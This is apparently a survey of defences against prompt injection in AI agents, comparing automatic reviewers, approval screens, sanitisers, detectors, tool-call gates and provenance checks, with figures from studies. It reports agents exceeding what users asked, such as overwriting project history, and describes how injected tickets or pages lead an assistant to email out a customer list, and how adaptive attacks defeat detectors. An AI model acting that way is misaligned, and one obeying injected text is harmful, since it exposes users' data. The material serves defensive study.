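Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. The reviewer cut that to three prompts, which gives the user far more time for each, assuming it forwarded the right ones. The reviewer refused 99.3% of OpenAI's synthetic injection attacks aimed at running hostile code or stealing data. But Trębacz and colleagues found that testers could sometimes mislead it, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee of security.

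Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both companies' reviewers on 72 injection scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's reviewer. But this is almost no evidence about the reviewer, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without it. The results are more informative for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review, though the sandbox may have contributed to the fall. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. The test did not include people approving the same calls, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better.

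Automatic reviewers also miss unwanted actions that no attacker caused. In Anthropic's earlier tests, its reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had done more than the user wanted. In most of the misses that the company examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. If asked, the user could have said at once whether they agreed. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

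### One call, a whole plan or a standing rule

Some products also ask the user to approve a whole plan before the agent starts work, not just single calls. In Claude Code, users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, according to Anthropic. They evidently read the plans, though they may reject many of them over the quality of the approach and not its safety.

A sensible plan can also leave out an important detail. "Read the ticket, find the refund policy and email the customer", for example, omits the address the agent will use. The software must therefore check that later calls follow the plan, and check their arguments. If the agent writes the plan after reading a hostile ticket, the attacker may have influenced the plan too, and the employee would have to spot any step the attacker added.

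Designers also have to choose when to ask for approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 people preferred confirming an agent's work partway through to confirming it only at the end. That preference does not show that they caught more attacks. Approval for an email has to come before it is sent, because approval afterwards is useless.

Another common option is "always allow". It saves time, but Wang and colleagues found that permissions in most products only grow during a session. If a tired employee clicks "always allow" for mail to customers, the permission also covers mail to an attacker who has become a customer by buying something. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may just result from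 fatigue.

Users could instead write rules in advance about consequences they understand, such as spending money or deleting something. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

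One group approved or refused every action. A second saw only the actions that a model had not already allowed. The third set "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence:

| Design | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent, including setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| Model screens actions first | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 s |
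| User sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s |

The rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They set 114 of 140 rules to "ask", and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under this design, 133 had a person's approval.

In the second group, the model passed all seven unrequested actions to the user for approval, while cutting the number of approval prompts by almost half. People still approved 46% of the actions it had flagged.

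These were not attacks, and people may have wanted some of the extra help. Almost everyone, for example, let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. An unrequested lounge pass is also easier to excuse than a payment to a stranger. Yan added more people to the third group after the random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable. The results are still a reason not to assume that a rule set to "ask" will protect the user, since it only postpones the decision.

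### Showing the consequence of an action

Sometimes nothing in the proposed call looks wrong. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A hostile note from a supplier leads the agent to put the raw invoice data in a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and recipient are permitted, and the filename is ordinary. To see the problem, the reviewer has to know what went into the file and remember the original restriction.

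The Cumulative Consent Ledger is a screen designed to show the reviewer the user's restriction, quoted word for word, along with the exact tool, file and recipient. Just above the approval buttons, a sentence explains that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the events behind that sentence to check them. The screen does not show whether the action breaks the restriction, so the reviewer still has to decide.

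Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers equally among four approval screens. Each person made 12 decisions, six about safe requests and six about unsafe ones. The first screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact arguments. The third also showed the user's restriction and a full chronological log. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the action's consequence.

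| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The added benefit of the ledger over a full log is less certain. After adjustment for the task and other factors, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the ledger, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the ledger may make no difference to safety. It did seem to save some time.

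The ledger was also no better than the log when the problem depended on a chain of steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with either screen. Hossain and colleagues think one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and suggest a diagram.

Half the requests in this study were unsafe, far more than an employee would normally see. If only one request in 1,000 were unsafe and approval rates stayed the same, people using the ledger would have about a three in four chance of stopping the unsafe request, but they would also refuse about 140 safe ones. People who almost never see an attack would probably approve more requests of both kinds. The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, and nobody has tested the ledger on staff who use it every day.

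The ledger depends on a monitor that records what the agent does, without relying on the agent's own account. When the agent writes a file using several inputs, the monitor treats all of them as possible sources, much as FIDES combines labels. The monitor compares the effect of a proposed action with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation", or, if part of the file's history is missing, "unknown".

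Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitor as an automatic gate that blocked both violations and unknowns. The table shows results for an agent using Llama 3.1 8B. "Violations detected" covers only those that depended on earlier steps, and "unsafe runs" is the share of 120 attacked runs in which a forbidden action went ahead:

| Monitor | Violations detected | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 43.3% |
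| Full monitor | 86.2% | 5.0% |
| Without links between files and their sources | 60.0% | 15.0% |
| Without the user's restriction | 37.5% | 22.5% |
| Full monitor, adaptive attack | 75.0% | 10.0% |
| Full monitor, some events missing | 63.8% | 6.7% |

With the full monitor, the agent completed 100 of 120 safe tasks (83.3%), compared with 104 (86.7%) without the gate. When some events were missing, it completed only 76.7%, because the gate blocked every action whose history it couldn't establish. The adaptive attack used a fixed strategy, so an attacker who kept adjusting to the monitor might do better.

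The gate stopped 46 of the 52 forbidden actions that would otherwise have run, while people using the ledger refused about three-quarters of unsafe requests. The cases were different, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to ask a person about something the monitor can already identify. Hossain and colleagues suggest asking about the unknown cases instead and telling the reviewer which evidence is missing, but they did not test this.

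### When to ask, and what to show

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sends a person only the calls that its rules neither forbid nor allow. It sorts actions by potential harm, as the shop's tiers do, and by whether they are reversible. The shop's assistant should therefore ask before emailing an unfamiliar address or issuing a large refund. At about 33 seconds per decision, an employee would spend 55 minutes a day on 100 prompts, but less than two minutes on three.

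Ordinary software should build the prompt from the arguments of the call that will actually run. If the assistant writes the explanation, a hostile ticket can influence what the employee reads. For goal (a), the shop's prompt might contain:

| On the screen | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|
| You asked: "Summarise ticket 4821 and email the customer the refund policy" | The employee's request |
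| Recipient: an address that matches no customer | The tool call and the customer database |
| Attachment: a file made from the customer list | The record of the file's sources |
| You cannot recall this email after sending it | The developer's description of the mail tool |

If the screen showed only the raw arguments, the employee would have to notice that the address is unfamiliar and guess what the file contains. A plain description of what the call will do is easier to judge, but it can be wrong if the records behind it are wrong, so the employee should also be able to open the file and see the full address. An attack can also make the approval screen show false information, so the software should still enforce its own rules after a person clicks "approve".

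For goal (b), the approval prompt would show the right customer and a plausible email that gives the refund period as 90 days. An employee who remembers that the period is 30 days would catch the mistake, but one who asked the assistant to look up the policy might not. The software could display the relevant sentence from the wiki beside the email, which would help unless the attacker had changed the wiki too.

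An approval prompt would not help the user whose own request contained the account number of someone posing as their landlord. They would have to confirm the number another way, such as by calling their landlord on a phone number they already had.

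## How do the controls compare, and which combinations work?

Most results so far come from teams that tested their own defence, using models and attacks they chose. Even for GPT-4o on AgentDojo with no defence, Das and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 35%, while Geng and colleagues measured 48%. A fair comparison has to test several controls against the same attack.

### Several controls under one attack

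Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues did this in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, using GPT-4o and one of AgentDojo's stock attacks:

| Defence | Attack success | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| Spotlighting | 41.7% | 71.7% | 55.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 27.8% | 85.5% | 67.3% |
| Argument minimiser | 18.2% | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| Detector | 8.0% | 41.5% | 21.1% |
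| Tool filter | 6.8% | 73.1% | 56.3% |
| LLM sanitiser | 0% | 74.1% | 69.2% |
| Sanitiser and minimiser | 0% | 58.4% | 58.6% |

The sanitiser is a language model that rewrites each tool response to remove any suspected injection. The minimiser checks the arguments of each tool call before the call runs and removes any data that the user's task does not seem to need, which mainly helps against data theft.

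The sanitiser gave the best combination of security and utility. Its benign utility was nine points below the undefended agent's, but both figures have margins of error of more than five points. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks on which the agent did worse with the sanitiser. The agent had made its own mistake in seven of them, and the sanitiser had deleted something the task needed in the other two.

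Adding the minimiser lowered benign utility by another 16 points and did not measurably improve security, because the sanitiser was already stopping every attack. This test therefore cannot show whether the minimiser would be a useful second layer against a better attack.

The detector blocked most attacks but halved benign utility. The drop was larger on τ-bench, a benchmark of conversational tasks, where benign utility fell from 51.7% to 6.9%, while the agent with the sanitiser completed 59.1% of tasks.

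The sanitiser needs a model call for every tool response, but it is faster than CaMeL. On attacked tasks in two of AgentDojo's environments, the agent took 3,348 seconds with the sanitiser and 8,417 seconds with CaMeL.

### Faulty scoring and weak attacks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues do not conclude that their sanitiser has solved the problem. They think its perfect score says more about the benchmarks.

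In some AgentDojo cases, the injection overwrites information the user's task depends on, such as the amount on a bill, so no agent could complete the task. The scoring also fails an agent that sends the right message plus an extra one. Correcting these faults raised the undefended agent's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%, so some of the drop in utility previously attributed to attacks was due to the benchmark.

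Agent Security Bench, another common benchmark, had a worse fault. It added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent had not chosen them, and counted any use of them as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%.

They also built a stronger attack with three stages. It starts with stock injections, then tries ones that look harmless. In the last stage, a language model with information about the defence revises the failed injections up to ten times. In AgentDojo's Slack environment, which is a hard case, the sanitiser stopped every attack in the first stage, but 30% succeeded by the end of the third. For PromptArmor, which asks a model to find and delete the injection, the attack success rate rose from 8% to 75.5%.

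### What adaptive attackers did to published defences

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on two small models. The defences included detectors, paraphrasing, delimiters, sandwiching and training on attacks. The attacker had full access to the model and the defence, and searched automatically for text that would beat both. Each defence failed against more than half the attacks.

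Part of that result reflects a stronger attack rather than a failed defence. Ordinary attacks succeeded only 9% of the time against one of the undefended models, and optimised attacks would probably have succeeded more often there too. The detection results are clearer. One detector flagged 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the optimised ones against one agent and 10% against the other. Zhan and colleagues did not measure utility.

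Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks can overstate how well it works. In Google's tests, Shi and colleagues ran attacks written for Gemini 2.0 on Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist injections, and the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. They then adapted the attacks to Gemini 2.5, and the best one succeeded 94.6% of the time in a calendar scenario and 53.6% in an email scenario. They also tested eight added defences on Gemini 2.0, each against three kinds of attack. In 16 of the 24 combinations, the attack adapted to the defence did at least as well as one prepared against the undefended model.

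The broadest of these studies is by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 defences, two of which deal with users who try to make a model produce harmful content and the other ten with prompt injection. They used automated search, reinforcement learning and a contest with more than 500 people. Their results for injection include:

| Defence | How it works | Attack success, adaptive |
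|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect injections | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

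AgentDojo's stock attacks had succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign and as little as 1% of the time against the two prompt-based defences. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem either. In a smaller set of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants together succeeded in every scenario.

Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power and, for attacks on detectors, the detector's confidence score for each attempt. They were testing whether the defences could be broken at all, so their figures do not estimate how often a real deployment would be breached. They still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

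Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested a cheaper and more realistic attacker, who sees only how often each attempt succeeds and has a language model improve the text over six rounds. They ran ten defences on five models, using three of AgentDojo's four environments. The results for GPT-4o-mini include:

| Defence | Benign utility | Attack success, stock | Attack success, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
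| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0% | 0% |

(The adaptive rate is sometimes lower than the stock rate because the attacker had to produce new text and could not fall back on the stock attack. A real attacker could use whichever worked better.)

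The last four defences restrict what the agent may do, and they held up much better than those that clean or mark text. ROPE, for example, traces the origin of each important argument and blocks values that come from untrusted text. However an attacker words a ticket, the theft still requires a payment to the attacker's account, and ROPE can block that account number because it came from the ticket.

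The adaptive attack succeeded more often when the user's request left more to the document. It got past PIGuard 17% of the time when the request specified the action and all the details, and 54% of the time when the request told the agent to do whatever a document said, though there were only 24 cases of the second kind. An employee who asks the shop's assistant to "deal with this ticket" therefore takes a greater risk than one who asks for a summary.

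How much restricting an agent's actions reduces its utility also depends heavily on the tasks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended requests, Progent reduced GPT-4o-mini's benign utility from 46.7% to 6.7%, while ROPE reduced it only to 43.3%. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn because it would have needed new policies for each environment.

A recent result suggests that training may hold up better than these studies imply. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, trained models against a simulated attacker rewarded for variety. Six kinds of adaptive attack then succeeded an average of 2.92% of the time against one model and 3.75% against the other. The attackers had no access to the models' internals, and the team tested its own defence, so an independent test could give a less favourable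 result.

Neither Zhan and colleagues nor Nasr and colleagues tested a gate that enforces rules on tool calls. Ma and colleagues tested four, but only against a modest attacker. None of the four studies covered provenance scores, schema validation, typed handoffs or human approval. The evidence against cleaning and tagging is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the other controls, several of which have been tested against fewer serious attacks.

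### Two attacks on the shop's assistant

The attacker wants the shop's assistant either to (a) email out the customer list or (b) tell a customer the wrong refund period. Suppose the attacker can open tickets and edit a supplier's web page that the shop copies into its wiki.

| Control | What it stops | What gets through | Cost in delay and utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning text | (a) and (b), if the ticket or page contains a recognisable instruction to the assistant | A demand worded like an ordinary customer request; a false refund period stated as a fact | Almost no delay with fixed rules, about 2 seconds with PISanitizer; may delete requests the employee wants carried out |
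| Scoring or restricting sources | (b) from the supplier's page, if the assistant searches only pages that managers control | Anything in the ticket; a hostile edit by someone with a manager's account | Little delay for a source filter; loses correct answers that exist only on other pages |
| Schema validation and typed handoffs | Instructions in the ticket's number, status or date; with a typed handoff, (a) as well | With validation alone, anything in the ticket's body; with a handoff, a wrong but valid number | Almost no delay for validation, an extra model call for a handoff; a handoff loses details that fit no category |
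| Untrusted-field tags | Many simple versions of (a) and (b), depending on the model | Attacks by someone who keeps trying; a false refund period stated as a fact | Extra tokens but no extra model call; the model may ignore legitimate requests |
| Tool-call rules | (a), if the rules check the recipient and who may see the attachment | (b), because the email goes to the right customer | Almost no delay for fixed rules, much more if a model plans the task first; benign utility fell by 3 points with Progent and by half with CapLite |
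| Approval by a person | (a), if the screen shows the recipient and the file, and the employee reads it | (b), unless the employee knows the right period; (a), if the employee clicks through | About half a minute per prompt; people also refuse some safe requests |

A rule on outgoing mail is the most dependable control for goal (a), because the attack has to send an email, which the rule can check. A typed handoff also works well, but the developer has to know in advance what the assistant will need from a ticket. The other four controls depend on the attacker's wording, the model, the employee's attention or where the attacker plants the text.

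For goal (b), the shop should restrict the search to the managers' pages and have the software copy the refund period from there.

### How much layers add

Suppose a cleaner misses 20% of attacks, a tag fails on 30% and a gate misses 25%. If these failures are independent, the share of attacks that get past all three is

0.20 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.015, or 1.5%.

Out of 1,000 attacks, 200 would get past the cleaner, 60 of those would also get past the tag, and 15 would get past the gate as well.

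But the failures may overlap. If the 200 attacks that pass the cleaner are also among the 300 that defeat the tag and the 250 that defeat the gate, all 200 succeed, and the combined miss rate is 20%. The other two layers have then added nothing. The general formula is

P(all miss) = P(cleaner misses) × P(tag fails, given that the cleaner missed) × P(gate misses, given that both failed).

For example, if the second and third probabilities are both 50%, then 5% of attacks succeed. A developer can only measure these conditional rates by running the layers together.

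Controls that look for the same thing are the most likely to miss the same attacks. Two detectors trained on similar examples, for instance, will tend to miss the same unusual wording. A cleaner and a rule about recipients are less likely to fail together, since wording that gets past the cleaner does not change the recipient's address. But a false refund period could pass both, so the shop should calculate a separate miss rate for each of the attacker's goals.

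An adaptive attacker also looks for attacks that all the combined controls miss, so miss rates measured on stock attacks understate the risk. Repeated attempts also help the attacker. If each ticket has an independent 1.5% chance of success, someone who sends 100 tickets has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

Adding layers also makes more legitimate tasks fail. Three controls that each wrongly stop 5% of tasks will together stop 14% if their mistakes are independent, and between 5% and 15% otherwise. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' results, the minimiser alone reduced benign utility by 13 points and the sanitiser alone by 9, but the two together reduced it by 25.

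### Passing the source record to the gate

Software can use a provenance record to rank search results. If the software keeps the record outside the prompt, the gate can also use it later to check what the assistant proposes to send.

In the shop, the software would record each document's origin and who can edit it as the document arrives. When the assistant drafted an email, the software would match the recipient, the attachment and any refund period in the text to those records:

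| Part of the email | Proposed value | Record | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The customer's address | From the customer database | Allow |
| Attachment | The customer list | Only staff may read it | Block |
| Refund period | 90 days | From the supplier's page, which outsiders can edit | Block, because only the managers' policy page may supply this |

The check in the third row stops a version of goal (b) that an ordinary mail gate would miss. It works because the shop knows in advance that refund periods matter and which page should supply them. AuthorityFlow similarly checks whether a source may supply a particular argument, and Hossain and colleagues' monitor traces attachments in a similar way.

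The software should pass the record itself to the gate, because a single trust score would be much less useful. The gate cannot work out from a score of 0.475 that a supplier's page may describe a warranty but may not set the shop's refund period.

As with other trust labels, everything the model writes after reading a hostile ticket would count as untrusted. The refund check avoids this by comparing the number in the email with the number on the policy page, but free text such as a summary has nothing as exact to compare. The check also fails if someone with a manager's account changes the policy page.

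### Combining a cleaner with a gate

*SPILLWAY*, by Lim, Chang and Lee, is one of the few systems whose developers tested a cleaner and a gate both separately and together. Its rules remove suspicious text from tool responses, as described earlier. The rest works like this:

1. When a tool that only reads data returns a response, the software records any address or account in a field meant for identities, such as an email's sender. It ignores addresses in free text.
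2. The cleaner removes suspicious text before the model reads the response, and keeps a copy of what it removed.
3. When the agent proposes an action, the gate looks at its target. It allows targets that the user named. It also allows recorded identities, unless they appear in free text too, and a few others that fixed rules cover.
4. For some blocked calls, a separate model judges whether the user's request implies the target. The software never asks it about a target that appears in the removed text.

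Step 4 helps when a user says "send this to the address in the meeting notes", which a strict gate would refuse.

The developers ran three small or older models in AgentDojo's four environments, using a stock attack. The averages were:

| Defence | Attack success | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 54.0% | 41.7% |
| SPILLWAY | 0% | 52.2% | 47.4% |
| ROPE | 0.5% | 39.5% | 34.5% |
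| DRIFT | 1.6% | 46.0% | 45.3% |
| Progent | 3.1% | 43.7% | 37.1% |
| MELON | 9.4% | 52.6% | 31.4% |

ROPE uses a model to decide which sources each task may draw on. In a separate test, it did better when its developers' stronger model made that decision. SPILLWAY added less than one model call and half a second per task, while MELON, Progent and DRIFT added 2 to 14 calls.

When the team tested the parts separately on one model, the gate stopped every attack without the cleaner. The perfect score therefore doesn't seem to depend on the cleaner, even though one of its rules matches the stock attack's own template. Adding the cleaner raised utility under attack by about ten points in two of the environments because the agent no longer worked on the attacker's task.

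The cleaner also protected the judge. When the user asked the agent to pay a bill, the judge approved a payment to the attacker's account if the cleaner was not running. When the cleaner was running, the account appeared in the text it had removed, so the software did not refer the payment to the judge. Here the cleaner gives the next layer evidence it would otherwise lack, which is better than adding another chance to catch the attack.

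The developers also replayed attacks from other studies. Those from PISmith, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded 0.6% of the time. But nobody had adapted these attacks to SPILLWAY. An adaptive attacker would concentrate on the judge and the fixed exceptions, because rewording free text cannot add an address to the recorded list.

In the shop, the attacker may not need to, because whoever opens a ticket is its sender. The attacker's address therefore goes into an identity field and becomes an acceptable recipient, so the gate could let the assistant send the customer list there. The developers tested attacks in which the attacker was the sender, but only one of them had worked even on the undefended agent, so the test provides little evidence. The shop would also need a confidentiality label on the customer list. SPILLWAY is not designed to prevent goal (b), because it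 checks where an action goes, not the message's content.

### Layers in commercial products

Shi and colleagues, who argue for defences at every layer, tested one combination in their calendar scenario:

| Defence | Attack success, adaptive |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 with a warning after the retrieved text | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5, trained to resist injections | 94.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 with the warning | 6.2% |

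The 6.2% result is slightly better than the 10% or so expected if the training and the warning acted independently. Training may make the warning more effective. But Google did not test the warning on Gemini 2.5 without the training, so the improvement could also come from the newer model's general ability.

Almost all the protection in this test came from the warning, which told the model not to reveal private information. This instruction helps against an attack that steals a passport number, but it would also obstruct a user who wanted to send the number to a travel agent. The researchers add that the warning may work less well against attacks that need several steps.

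OpenAI and Anthropic layer the defenses of their coding agents in a similar order. Both train the model to resist injections, run its commands in a sandbox that limits what they can reach, and have a second model review requests to go beyond those limits. The user handles the rest. The order matters because each layer leaves less work for the slower one after it. In OpenAI's sample of 10,000 actions, three reached the user.

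Published results rarely show how much each layer contributes. VentureBeat's figures for Anthropic's browser agent, for example, cover all its safeguards together, so a developer who can copy only one safeguard cannot tell which to choose.

Microsoft researchers have published both Spotlighting, which marks incoming text, and FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed to restrict outgoing tool calls. The adaptive tests suggest relying on FIDES and treating Spotlighting as a low-overhead addition.

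### Which controls suit which application

If a system only answers questions from a company's documents and cannot send email or make payments, the main danger is a false answer. The developer should first limit the search to pages that trusted staff control. If the system must also use outside pages, and several of them usually answer the same question, it can compare the answers it gets from each page, as ReliabilityRAG does. The developer should also remove hidden text, which takes little effort. A detector that discards whole documents is a poor choice, because injections are rare and most of its alarms would be false.

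A system that takes no actions still needs limits on the images and links in its answers, because these can leak private data. It has no use for approval prompts. Showing the passage behind each answer is more helpful, since a reader can then notice, for example, that a refund period came from a supplier's page.

An email assistant needs a gate first, because it reads strangers' messages and can also write to strangers. The gate should check the recipient against the task and the attachment against a list of who may see it. Neither check is enough alone, since the attacker may be a genuine customer. Adding a cleaner also helps, mostly because it keeps the assistant working on the employee's task during an attack.

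For routine tickets, the developer can go further and give the model that has the tools only a category and an order number. The software can then insert the approved policy text, which also protects against goal (b). Unusual tickets will not fit the categories, so for these the assistant could draft a reply for an employee to send. Buttons such as "summarise" and "send refund policy" would also be safer than an open request to deal with the ticket, because the attacks in *AutoDojo* worked much better on open requests. Approval prompts should be rare, perhaps only for an address that matches no customer.

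Coding agents are harder to protect with rules on tool calls, because many of them do most of their work through a single tool that runs shell commands. One free-form command probably gives a rule few separate arguments to check, so a gate that protects an email tool may not protect a shell. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, built a benchmark around such an agent, with 40 tasks and 56 attacks. They tested defences on the tasks where attacks worked best, using five models:

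| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard or Qwen Guard | 44% |
| Paraphrasing | 41.9% |
| Delimiters that name the source | 25.7% |
| Instructions that warn against injections | 14.3% |

The warning instructions did best, but the attacks were not adapted to them, and Nasr and colleagues broke similar defences more than 95% of the time with adaptive attacks. The warnings' effect on utility varied by model, from a gain of 42 points to a loss of 17. They are worth including because they take almost no work to add, as long as the developer tests them on the model in use.

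Products with more structured tools may be safer. Nguyen and colleagues reran 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex, using the same models, and only 22% succeeded again. But because they chose only attacks that had already worked once, some would have failed on any second attempt.

The main protection for a coding agent should therefore be a sandbox that contains no passwords or keys and can reach only a few network addresses. A hijacked agent then has little to steal and few places to send it. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a further check, Argus, which runs inside the operating system's kernel. Every program must go through the kernel to start a process or open a connection, so Argus can detect what a command actually does, even if the agent has hidden the action in a script.

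A sandbox cannot stop an agent from making harmful changes to the code it was asked to edit, because the agent needs write access to that code. Someone has to review the changes before they are deployed, paying particular attention to new packages, network connections and changes to permissions.
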